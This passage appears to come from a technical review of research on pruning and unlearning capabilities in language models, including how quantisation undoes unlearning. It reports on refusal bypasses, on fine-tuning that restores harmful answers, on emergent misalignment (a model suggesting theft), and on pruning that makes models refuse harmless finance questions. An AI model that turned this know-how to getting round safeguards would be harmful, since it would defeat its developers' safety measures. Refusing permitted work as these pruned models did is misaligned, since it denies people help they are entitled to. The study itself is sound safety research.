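Deleting this set of weights made the models much worse at giving harmful answers, even when the testers had disabled refusal, but did not remove the ability completely. An automatic classifier rated answers from 0 to 1 for how willing and how useful they were. The average score fell by more than 90 per cent in several tests. In the hardest test, which combined two ways of getting round refusals, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46.

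The effect also carried over between kinds of harm. Editing weights chosen from answers about malicious software, for example, also reduced hate speech, even though Orgad and colleagues had removed any examples that belonged to both categories. The sets of weights chosen for different harms overlapped substantially with one another but hardly at all with a set chosen for answering trivia questions.

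Deleting a matched random set of weights changed neither harmful answers nor general abilities. Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers, but less than deleting the top-ranked ones, especially in the hardest test. So there is no sharp boundary between the weights that matter for harmful answers and those that don't, although the top of the ranking offers the best trade-off.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether their method could remove any ability just as cleanly by applying it to factual knowledge, with answers to trivia questions as the target. It could not, since the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy in all three models. They suggest that factual recall relies on weights that many other abilities use.

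This control is slightly confounded, because a useful harmful answer needs facts. A model that has lost many facts would score lower for harmfulness even if separate weights handled factual knowledge and harmful answers. The result still shows that the method doesn't make every target look separable. But a task that needs few facts, such as simple reasoning about a given text, would better test whether factual knowledge is entangled with other abilities.

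### Generating harm and recognising it

The study found a double dissociation between giving harmful answers and refusing to give them. Deleting one set of weights impaired harmful answers but left refusal intact, while deleting a different set removed refusal but left the ability to give harmful answers. It is therefore hard to attribute the loss of that ability to its fragility alone.

Orgad and colleagues also report that the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, but the evidence for this is weaker. The pruned models refused so many of these questions that the researchers had to bypass the refusals to test the models' understanding. Llama's explanations then scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6 before pruning, and the 14-billion-weight Qwen's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Llama kept much of its understanding of harm but became clearly worse at telling harmless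 requests from harmful ones, classifying 32 per cent of harmless requests as harmful, compared with 2 per cent before pruning.

A similar spillover affected ordinary requests, but standard tests of general ability did not reveal it. Scores on those tests changed little, apart from a drop in following instructions. On harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some that models learn to refuse, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2 to 70 per cent. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the smaller one apologised first in 73 per cent of cases and the larger one in 46 per cent.

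The two abilities also differ in how their weights are spread over the layers. Deleting the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as deleting them everywhere. Deleting the weights for harmful answers in a quarter of Llama's layers was never enough, though deleting them in one half was. In the Qwen models, no block of half the layers was enough. So a set can contain only one weight in 100,000 and still extend through most of the network.

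### The effect of alignment training

The separation seems to come largely from alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues measured how far they could reduce harmful answers while losing at most 5 points in trivia accuracy. The reduction was 48 per cent in the raw Llama 3.1 8B and 92 per cent in the aligned version. The raw Qwen models already showed good separation, but they also refused some requests, so their earlier training probably included alignment data.

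The open model OLMo 3 7B made it possible to follow the change, because its developers published versions from successive stages of training. With refusal disabled and a loss of up to 10 points allowed, pruning reduced harmful answers by 39 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. The reduction was 94 per cent after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer good answers over bad ones. (These tests drew on the same collection of requests that the researchers had used to choose the weights, so they probably overstate the effect on new ones.)

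A change between these two versions made harmful answers easier to separate from other abilities. The cause may have been the preference training itself or just more training, and Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment is needed to find out. Among the aligned Qwen models, separation also increased with size. The model with 1.5 billion weights showed none, the one with 7 billion showed some, and the two largest showed the most.

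If alignment training creates the separation, the separation may not exist for abilities that models never learn to refuse. That origin would also help explain the spillover, since training a model to be cautious about a topic could tie harmless questions about it to the same weights.

### Partial recovery

Further training on a few harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' harmful answers. So although the pruning permanently deleted weights, it had mostly suppressed the knowledge behind those answers rather than removed it.

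The recovery was incomplete, and the automatic classifier only partly detected this. A language model rated the retrained models' answers by how useful they would be to a malicious user, and the pruned models scored lower than the unpruned ones. Some answers looked like harmful responses but lacked their substance.

Training on harmless instructions, which tends to weaken refusals, also brought back some harmful answers in the pruned models. The pruned Llama still gave 88 per cent fewer harmful answers than an unpruned Llama with the same training, but the reduction for the largest Qwen was only 32 per cent. This kind of pruning therefore offers limited and uneven protection for a model that other people can fine-tune.

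### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad advice can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to give poor medical advice may suggest theft when asked about a marital problem. Orgad and colleagues asked whether this spread to other subjects depends on a small set of weights.

The researchers used three collections of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. For each one, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 more prompts on the same subject. They used these answers to score the original model's weights, then deleted the selected weights before fine-tuning that model on the same 5,000 examples. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment if it was misaligned, coherent and on a different subject from the fine-tuning examples.

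Pruning the chosen weights before training reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and on all three subjects. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour as well as unpruned ones did, even on the prompts the researchers used to choose the weights, so pruning hadn't simply stopped them from learning. In most cases, weights chosen for one subject also reduced emergent misalignment after training on another.

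Matched random pruning had no such effect, and deleting the weights behind harmful responses helped only occasionally. Emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, although both look like a general tendency to do harm. The pruning based on the extreme sports advice also made one version of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model much worse at coding.

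The narrow behaviour doesn't need these weights, but its spread to other subjects partly depends on them. This experiment tests what training can build on, whereas an ablation after training would test what the finished model relies on. Developers might be able to use such weights to limit what a model learns from bad data, if they could find them without first training a misaligned copy.

### Necessary but not exclusive

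Similar patterns appear in attention heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablated many different random sets of heads and estimated each head's effect from the results. If row $i$ of a table $\Phi$ marks the heads ablated in run $i$, and $y_i$ is the model's score in that run, their method finds the effects $x$ that minimise

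$$\frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert x\rVert_1$$

where $M$ is the number of runs and $\beta_0$ is the score with no ablation. The last term pushes most of the effects to zero, which suits a skill that depends on only a few heads. With this method, 100 to 400 runs were enough for a model with 1,024 heads.

Ablating the top five mathematics attention heads in six Llama and Qwen models lowered GSM8K scores by 23 to 61 points, but lowered average scores on general tests by no more than 1.3 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads accounted for most of the loss. Earlier research had found that one of these attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, which is independent evidence that both are involved in mathematics.

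However, Bair and colleagues had first set aside what they call universal heads, which many abilities need. Ablating just one of these in Llama 3.1 8B lowered mathematics scores by 81 points, coding scores by 63 and general test scores by 38. On one set of programming problems, the model then answered every question with a function that checks whether a number is prime. Mathematics depends on this head at least as much as on the mathematics heads. The models also performed poorly when most heads other than the task-specific ones were ablated. The "mathematics heads" are therefore the heads that mathematics needs and other skills mostly don't, and they may be only a small part of what mathematics needs.

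A head can be linked to the wrong capability. Bair and colleagues looked for attention heads responsible for hazardous knowledge, using the WMDP questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In two small Llama models, ablating a single head reduced WMDP scores to chance. It also reduced scores to chance on MMLU, which covers ordinary subjects in the same multiple-choice format. The head apparently helped the models answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Someone who tested only the hazardous questions might have concluded that the ablation had removed the hazardous knowledge.

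Quite different failures can involve many of the same attention heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of heads whose loss makes a model's storytelling resemble that of people with particular language disorders. Disabling some sets produced broken grammar, and disabling others produced fluent nonsense. In each set, restoring any one head brought the output back below a classifier's threshold for that disorder, yet the sets for different disorders overlapped considerably.

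Very broad abilities may have no separable part. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes attempts to remove 24 language abilities, one at a time, from a small Llama model. Removing "language generation" lowered the model's score on that ability only from 100 to 78 per cent, but raised its perplexity from 11 to 51.

A part of a network can help one skill and harm another. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, removed up to three attention heads from each of three small models and improved their scores on new questions. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, whose arithmetic score rose from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent.

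Nguyen and colleagues explain how this could happen with a simplified model that learns two tasks. Both tasks have an input $U$, which is either 1 or −1. The first task requires the model to ignore $U$, and the second requires it to multiply $U$ by $a$. The model has to treat $U$ the same way in both tasks, so the best compromise is to multiply it by $a/2$, which gives a squared error of $a^2/4$ on each. They prove that training can concentrate this conflicting feature in particular heads. Removing the feature lowers the error on the first task to zero and raises the error on the second to $a^2$. Whether this also happens in real language models is unknown.

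A set of weights can be necessary for coding without being used only for coding. If the weights also support other skills, deleting them to remove coding damages those skills too. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the coding region would stop the model from writing programs, but would also remove most of its mathematical ability.

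## Why lower precision can undo an edit

Ablation sets weights to zero, which is a large change. Most unlearning methods change each weight far less, and people who run a model often round its weights afterwards. If the rounding is much coarser than the changes, the unlearned model may end up almost identical to the original.

### Rounding to the nearest step

The simplest kind of quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step $s$. With $N$ bits, a common choice is

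$$Q(w) = s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is over all the weights that share the step.

Suppose the largest weight is 0.75. With 4 bits, the step is 0.75/8, or about 0.094. Weights of 0.20 and 0.21 are 2.1 and 2.2 steps from zero, so both round to two steps, or 0.188. An edit that moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.21 therefore disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.75/128, or about 0.0059. The same two weights round to 34 and 36 steps, or 0.199 and 0.211, so the edit survives.

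Rounding can also magnify a change. At 4 bits, the boundary between rounding to two steps and rounding to three is 0.234. An edit from 0.23 to 0.24 is as small as the first one, but it moves the rounded weight from 0.188 to 0.281.

Since the largest weight sets the step, one big weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others. Quantisers therefore usually compute a separate step for each row of a matrix, or for each group of 64 or 128 weights. Methods that also round activations have the same problem with outlier features. Two popular quantisers, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to reduce the errors that rounding causes.

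### Forgotten text returns at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether unlearning survives rounding. They used MUSE, a benchmark with two forget sets, one of BBC news articles and one of the Harry Potter novels. They unlearned each set with gradient ascent and with NPO. They ran each method in three ways: alone, with ordinary training on a retain set, and with a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set.

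With either kind of retain term, the models kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but after 4-bit rounding they had 83 per cent. The table shows the results for the news articles. The verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the real text, and retained knowledge is the score on questions about the retain set. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

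| Model | Verbatim, full precision | Verbatim, 8-bit | Verbatim, 4-bit | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
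| NPO + KL penalty | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 33.3 | 48.8 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | – | 18.5 | 55.0 | 46.5 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits hardly affected the unlearned models. At 4 bits, three of the four scored almost the same as the rounded original. Their retained knowledge also rose to the original's level, although rounding normally lowers it, so rounding seems to have turned them back into the original model. The model trained without the articles recovered nothing, so the unlearned models must still have held the text in their weights. The model unlearned by gradient ascent without a retain term scored zero at every precision, but only because the unlearning had ruined it.

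Rounding raises the scores for exact wording the most, and the model had kept many of the facts even before rounding. NPO with retain training cut the verbatim score from 58.4 to 0.3, but it lowered the score on questions about the same articles only from 63.9 to 46.1. Rounding then raised the question score to 51.4.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to small weight updates. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, at least ten times lower than in ordinary training, and the retain term discourages large changes. Most weights therefore stay so close to their old values that 4-bit rounding maps the old and new values to the same number, whereas the finer steps of 8-bit rounding keep them distinct.

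Measurements in *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) seem to support this. After gradient ascent with retain training on the news articles, the weights of Llama 2 7B had changed by 0.00003 on average, and 83 per cent of them hadn't changed at all. After 4-bit rounding, more than 99.9 per cent had the same value as in the original model.

But 99 per cent of the weights also matched at 8 bits, where unlearning usually survives. In a 7-billion-weight model, the remaining 1 per cent is 70 million weights, which may be enough to preserve the change. A high share of matching weights therefore does not by itself explain the failure.

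### Why small changes should survive

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, a paper from December 2026, argue that small changes to many weights should normally survive coarse rounding. Take a step of 0.094 and shift many weights by 0.01. If the weights start out evenly spread between the rounding boundaries, about 11 per cent of them will cross one. Each of those moves by a full step, so the average shift is still 0.01. For any shift $\delta$ smaller than the step,

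$$P(\text{crossing}) = \frac{|\delta|}{s}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[Q(w+\delta) - Q(w)\big] = \delta$$

The result for a single weight is almost random, but the randomness averages out over many weights. Suppose 10 million weights each shift by 0.00003, the average that Mishra and Mehreen measured. With a step of 0.094, about 3,200 of them cross a rounding boundary, give or take 57. The total shift after rounding is therefore usually within about 2 per cent of the total before it, even though each shift is about 3,000 times smaller than the step.

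This works only if the weights' positions between the boundaries are unrelated to which weights the update moves. Yuan and Yuan present it as a simplified model. Still, it means that the small size of the updates can't be the whole explanation, and that something must also have put them where rounding removes them.

### Weights that training could not move

Yuan and Yuan trace much of the failure to bfloat16, the number format in which unlearning programs store weights during training. Bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps between values are wider for larger weights. After each training step, the program rounds the new weight to the nearest available value. If the step is less than half a gap, the weight returns to its previous value. The next step starts from that same value, so small steps never add up.

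The usual optimiser, AdamW, makes steps of roughly the size of the learning rate. With a step of 0.00001, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Size of the weight | Gap between values | Half a gap | Effect of a step of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0078 to 0.0156 | 0.000061 | 0.000031 | None |
| 0.0039 to 0.0078 | 0.000031 | 0.000015 | None |
| 0.0020 to 0.0039 | 0.000015 | 0.000008 | The weight moves by one gap |

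Weights larger than $2^{-8}$, or about 0.0039, are therefore frozen. In Llama 2 7B, only 17.5 per cent of the weights are smaller than that. When Yuan and Yuan unlearned the news articles with Zhang and colleagues' program, 17 per cent of the weights changed, and 99 per cent of those were below this threshold. The other 83 per cent stayed frozen, the same share that Mishra and Mehreen found. With open-unlearning, another widely used program, between 88 and 95 per cent of the weights were frozen, depending on the model.

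An update is most vulnerable to 4-bit rounding when it changes weights near zero. In a group whose largest weight is 0.07, everything within 0.0044 of zero rounds to zero. The weights that can move all start within 0.0039 of zero, and they can't leave that range because the next gap between representable values is too wide for the update to cross. They round to zero both before and after unlearning, so rounding erases the update completely. At 8 bits, the same range spans about 14 steps, so many of the weights cross a rounding boundary and the averaging argument applies again.

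Five of the seven public code collections that Yuan and Yuan examined store weights this way by default on a single GPU. Open-unlearning switches to more precise 32-bit copies when it runs on several GPUs, so the same experiment can give different results on different hardware.

### Changing only the write-back

To test this explanation, Yuan and Yuan repeated NPO with retain training on the news articles and changed only how the program rounds weights when it saves them. They used stochastic rounding, which picks one of the two neighbouring values at random and is more likely to pick the nearer one. If neighbouring values are 0.000061 apart, a step of 0.00001 moves the weight by the whole gap 16 per cent of the time, so small steps add up on average.

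The share of weights that changed rose from 17 to 92 per cent. After rounding to FP4, a 4-bit format with a wide gap around zero, the verbatim score was 0.09 instead of 30.2. Storing the weights in 32 bits during training worked nearly as well, with a score of 0.45. Giving only the optimiser's running averages more precision didn't help, because the weights still froze when they were written back.

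This comparison isn't entirely fair, because after ten passes through the data the models with stochastic rounding had changed far more than the others and had forgotten more than they needed to. Yuan and Yuan therefore also stopped training early, when the models had forgotten roughly the same amount. FP4 rounding then raised the verbatim score from 9.1 to 34.0 with ordinary write-back, but only from 10.8 to 12.8 with stochastic rounding. A second set of runs gave similar results.

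Another experiment tested whether it matters which weights change. It used a model with 1 billion weights, stored in 32 bits so that none froze, and allowed unlearning to change only 9.3 per cent of them. FP4 rounding raised the probability of the forgotten answers by 26 points when the changed weights were those nearest zero, but didn't raise it when they were random or large weights.

The size of the changes also matters. Restricting the 7-billion-weight model to changes near zero reproduced only part of the recovery, with a verbatim score of 8 instead of about 30. In the smaller model, raising the learning rate by 40 per cent cut the recovery from 26 to 7 points, although almost all the changes were still near zero. Zhang and colleagues were therefore partly right about small updates.

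No comparison has more than three runs per setting, and some have only one. Stochastic rounding also doesn't protect against every quantiser. It reduced the recovery by only 30 to 50 per cent with coarse rounding to evenly spaced 4-bit values.

The results for GPTQ conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that GPTQ brought back as much text as simple rounding. In a single run, Yuan and Yuan found that it brought back a lot of text with one step size per row, but little with one step size per group of 128 weights. Group size may explain the difference, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report theirs.

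In larger models, freezing may stop unlearning from working at all. Yuan and Yuan trained 4 of the 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B to forget facts about invented authors. With ordinary write-back, the probability of the answers it was meant to forget fell only from 60 to 58 per cent. With stochastic rounding it fell to 8 per cent, but the probability of the answers it was meant to keep also fell, from 60 to 41 per cent.

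### Larger or more concentrated updates

A higher learning rate can enlarge updates that are too small, but it can also lower the verbatim score after FP4 rounding. With ordinary write-back, doubling the rate to 0.00002 cut that score to 0.9 in a single run by Yuan and Yuan, and a rate of 0.0001 cut it to zero. At 0.0001, a step can change weights with magnitudes up to 0.03, so most of the model can change.

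But large steps throughout a model can damage its other knowledge. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose SURE, which trains only the attention heads and MLPs with the largest gradients on the forget set, at 5 to 20 times the usual learning rate. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, use LoRA instead. They train the low-rank correction at 10 to 70 times the usual rate, then add it to the weights before rounding. The table shows the scores on the Harry Potter novels, all at 4 bits:

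| Remedy | Unlearning method | Verbatim, without remedy | Verbatim, with remedy | Retained knowledge, without | Retained knowledge, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | Gradient ascent + retain training | 17.9 | 0.0 | 51.9 | 46.2 |
| SURE | Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 75.6 | 16.4 | 51.3 | 35.5 |
| SURE | NPO + retain training | 66.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
| SURE | NPO + KL penalty | 70.9 | 16.1 | 50.4 | 34.9 |
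| LoRA | Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| LoRA | Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 0.0 | 0.1 | 44.1 | 50.3 |
| LoRA | NPO + retain training | 41.2 | 20.3 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| LoRA | NPO + KL penalty | 38.7 | 17.0 | 48.5 | 42.0 |

SURE prevents most of the recovery but lowers retained knowledge by 6 to 16 points. Some of that loss is expected from real forgetting, since without SURE the models drift back towards the original and regain its knowledge. But a model trained without the novels scores 62 on retained knowledge at 4 bits, so SURE falls well short of the ideal. The damage can also reach knowledge unrelated to the novels, which a retain set of fan-wiki pages evidently doesn't protect. With gradient ascent and retain training, SURE cut the score on TriviaQA, a test of general trivia, from the original model's 9.1 to zero.

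The study by Abitante and colleagues provides less evidence about whether LoRA prevents recovery, because ordinary unlearning with a retain term never gave a higher verbatim score at 4 bits than at full precision. On the novels, LoRA often improved the balance between forgetting and retained knowledge. On the news articles, NPO with LoRA reproduced more of the text than NPO without it (38 against 24 with retain training).

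Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, choose whole layers. Their method scores layer $\ell$ by

$$\mathrm{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\lVert\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\rVert + \varepsilon}$$

and trains the layers with the highest scores, adding more if the model hasn't forgotten enough. A high score means that the layer strongly affects the forget set and has little effect on the retain set ($\varepsilon$ just prevents division by zero). In Llama 3.2 1B, the verbatim score on a set of facts was 12 at full precision, 20 at 8 bits and 24 at 4 bits. SURE combined with NPO also reached 24 at 4 bits. The layer method's advantage in retained knowledge shrank from 9 points at full precision to about 2. Choosing layers this way therefore doesn't prevent the forgotten material from coming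 back.

SURE may work more because of its high learning rate than because it chooses the right parts. Yuan and Yuan found that at the usual learning rate, 92 per cent of the weights it selected were frozen. This explanation would also fit the experiments in which random weights did as well as carefully chosen ones.

Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, is meant to force larger weight changes by penalising the model if its logits on the forget set are too close to the original model's. They report that this helps, but their results on the news articles don't support this. At 4 bits, the verbatim score was between 24 and 37 in the ten settings they tried, compared with 24 without the penalty and 36 for the rounded original. Many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the logits, so the penalty doesn't force any particular weight across a rounding boundary.

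Stochastic rounding can also do harm. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the probability of the answers to forget from 36 to 4 per cent after FP4 rounding, and raised that of the answers to keep from 50 to 91 per cent. But with gradient ascent and retain training on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probability of the answers to keep fell to 6 per cent. The frozen weights had been limiting the effect of training, and once they could move, the old learning rate was too high. Yuan and Yuan recommend checking how many weights move during training, and adjusting the write-back and the learning rate together.

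Some newer unlearning methods seem to withstand rounding without a special remedy. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised its verbatim score on the news articles only from 1 to 6. The score on questions about the articles rose from 19 to 29, still below the 35 scored by a rounded model that had never seen them. *KUDA* (2026), which works on internal representations, reports no consistent recovery of hazardous knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's general usefulness.

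### Editing, unlearning and compressing the same model

Factual edits also have to survive compression. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, mostly on Llama 3 8B, and usually tried both orders. They made the edits in batches of 50 with MEMIT, LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the approximate percentage of edits that worked when they combined each editor with 4-bit quantisation:

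| Editor | AWQ, better order | AWQ, worse order | GPTQ, better order | GPTQ, worse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99 | 95 | 79 | 43 |
| MEMIT | 93 | 92 | 84 | 81 |
| LoRA | 100 | 92 | 58 | 21 |

Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that compressing before editing worked better with AWQ, while editing first worked better with GPTQ. They don't explain the difference. The edit still gets rounded when the model is compressed first, because they had to decompress the model to edit it and then compress it again. Under GPTQ, MEMIT's edits held up best and LoRA's did worst by a wide margin, so a low-rank update isn't reliably safe from rounding.

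The unlearning tests used the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, where guessing would score 25 per cent. After RMU and 4-bit AWQ, the model scored 27 or 28 per cent, depending on which was applied first, so the hazardous knowledge did not return. With GPTQ, the order changed RMU's result by 18 points. Unlearning before compressing generally worked better.

RMU survived 4-bit AWQ, while much of the MUSE text came back. Using another model, Yuan and Yuan also saw no serious recovery on hazardous cybersecurity questions. In the layers they trained for those tests, at most 22 per cent of the weights stayed unchanged, compared with 83 per cent on the news articles. Multiple-choice questions may also be less sensitive than a test of exact wording.

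Unlearning can undo edits as well. With RMU, at least 96 per cent of edits worked whether they were made before or after unlearning. With gradient ascent plus a retain term, 99 per cent of fine-tuned edits worked in one order and 32 per cent in the other, presumably the one in which unlearning came last and overwrote the edits.

Much of this would not have shown up on a general knowledge test. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined MEMIT with a pruning method called Wanda, the order in which they applied the two made no difference to the MMLU score but changed the success of the edits by 24 points.

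### What 4-bit rounding harms first

Even without an edit, rounding doesn't affect all abilities equally. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) gives these scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

| Test | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.4 | 61.4 | 49.1 | 24.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 51.3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |

At 4 bits, the model lost 3 per cent of its knowledge score and 10 per cent of its mathematics score. At 3 bits, it lost about a fifth of its knowledge score and four fifths of its mathematics score. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern. In its fitted formulas, reasoning is nearly 40 per cent more sensitive to the number of bits than recalling or applying knowledge. As with pruning, one likely reason is that answers with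 several steps are easier to spoil.

The effect of rounding also varies by subject and language. In small models, *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding lowered scores about half as much in subjects that rely on recall, such as law and psychology, as in sciences that need several steps of reasoning. Scores also fell much more on questions translated into a language than on questions originally written in it. For instance, Qwen 3.5 4B lost only 1 point on native Swahili questions, although it lost 8 on native Yoruba ones.

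Coding ability has held up fairly well at 4-bit precision. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) reports that 4-bit models mostly still write working programs, though models quantised with one method did noticeably worse on complex tasks. The coding regions that Kum and colleagues found also remained necessary for coding after 4-bit rounding.

Exact memory of training text is among the first things a model loses when its weights are rounded to lower precision. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) gave three Pythia models the first 32 tokens of passages they were known to have memorised and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. Rounding the largest model, with 1 billion weights, to a 4-bit format called NF4 preserved 96 per cent of its general ability, measured by perplexity, but only 72 per cent of the memorised passages. The model with 410 million weights kept 58 per cent of its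 general ability and 27 per cent of the passages.

Sasi suggests that memorised text depends on finely tuned weights that rounding easily disrupts. But a recited passage, like a function call, has to be right in every token, so getting 1 per cent of tokens wrong would be enough to produce the 72 per cent result. The memories may therefore be no more fragile than the rest of the model. Either way, rounding is no substitute for unlearning, since the largest model could still recite most of what it had memorised.

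## What unlearning does to related knowledge

The retain–forget trade-off is the relationship between how much of the forget set a model loses and how much it keeps of everything else. With most methods, training for longer or at a higher learning rate makes the model forget more and retain less. Plotting retention against forgetting across these settings gives a curve for each method. One method is better than another if its curve is higher, meaning that the model retains more at the same level of forgetting.

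*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares unlearning methods on RWKU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about famous people. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 8B. The forget score measures how much of the correct answers about those people the model still gives, so lower is better. The neighbour score measures the same thing for related facts that the model should keep.

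| Method | Forget score | Neighbour score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| RULE | 30.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| KARU | 22.6 | 71.1 | 63.0 |

Each row is one point on a method's curve. NPO and RULE, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning, caused about the same amount of forgetting, so their rows are directly comparable. NPO preserved 11 points more of the neighbouring facts. Gradient ascent preserved more than either but caused almost no forgetting. Xu and colleagues' own method, KARU, caused more forgetting than NPO and preserved one point less, so comparing those two requires the rest of both curves. Xu and colleagues report that a version of KARU has 79 per cent more area under its curve than RULE, but they first rescaled both axes to the range shown in their plot, so the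 percentage depends on that range.

The measured damage from unlearning depends as much on which retained knowledge is tested as on which method is used. Every method looked almost harmless on MMLU, but the neighbour score fell by 8 to 26 points.

### What a retain set protects

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget malaria but keep the rest of medicine. The retain set contains texts on pneumonia, heart disease and broken bones, and training on these texts preserves the model's predictions for them. The objective does not cover dengue, which mosquitoes also spread, or hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus.

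Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove for a simple linear classifier that training on a retain set can fully repair the retained examples and still leave unseen neighbours damaged. In a small example of this, every question has two features, "treatment" and "infection". The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, where 0 means undecided.

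A question about treating pneumonia has the features (1, 1), and its correct score is 2. A model trained on this question alone would have the weights (1, 1), the smallest that give a score of 2. A question about how malaria spreads has the features (0, 1). To remove the model's knowledge of malaria, the developer trains it to be undecided on this question, with a score of 0, while keeping the pneumonia score at 2. Only the weights (2, 0) do both.

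The model answers the pneumonia question exactly as well as before, but it does worse on a question about how dengue spreads, which appeared in neither set. That question has the features (0.5, 2), so its score falls from 2.5 with the weights (1, 1) to 1 with the weights (2, 0), and the probability of the right answer drops from 92 to 73 per cent. In general, how much worse the model does on an unseen question depends on how much of the question's feature vector lies along the directions of the forget set.

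With only two features, adding dengue to the retain set wouldn't help, because no weights could meet all three requirements. A larger model has more capacity, but the developer would still have to think to include dengue.

A model that had never been trained on malaria would give the malaria question a score of 1, by extending what it learned from pneumonia. Dolgova and Stich argue that the damage comes from forcing a different score, here 0. If the developer had aimed for 1, the weights would have stayed at (1, 1) and the dengue score would not have changed. They therefore train a small model on retained examples close to the forget set and use its predictions as the target. In their tests on image classifiers, not language models, this brought unlearned models closer to retrained ones, especially near the forget set. A drawback is that a model with a score of 1 still leans towards the right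 answer about malaria.

### Damage by topic

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far damage spreads from one topic to others. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They removed each of the 100 forget sets from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the unwanted tokens made less likely. They measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics.

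In all six combinations of model and method, the average damage was greatest on the forget set and smallest on the other topics. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. For this combination, the researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics.

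Distance seems to matter less when damage is measured by question accuracy than by perplexity. Outside the forget set, the drop in accuracy was only 0.7 points smaller on a different topic, so most of that damage seems to be general. The model's accuracy on the forget-set questions had fallen only from 61 to 52 per cent, but its accuracy elsewhere had already fallen by about a third as much. NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage, but they also forgot much less, raising perplexity on the forget set by at most 65 per cent, so it is unclear whether their curves are better than gradient ascent's.

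Su and colleagues also tried to forecast the damage before any unlearning. They defined it relative to the forgetting achieved:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}$$
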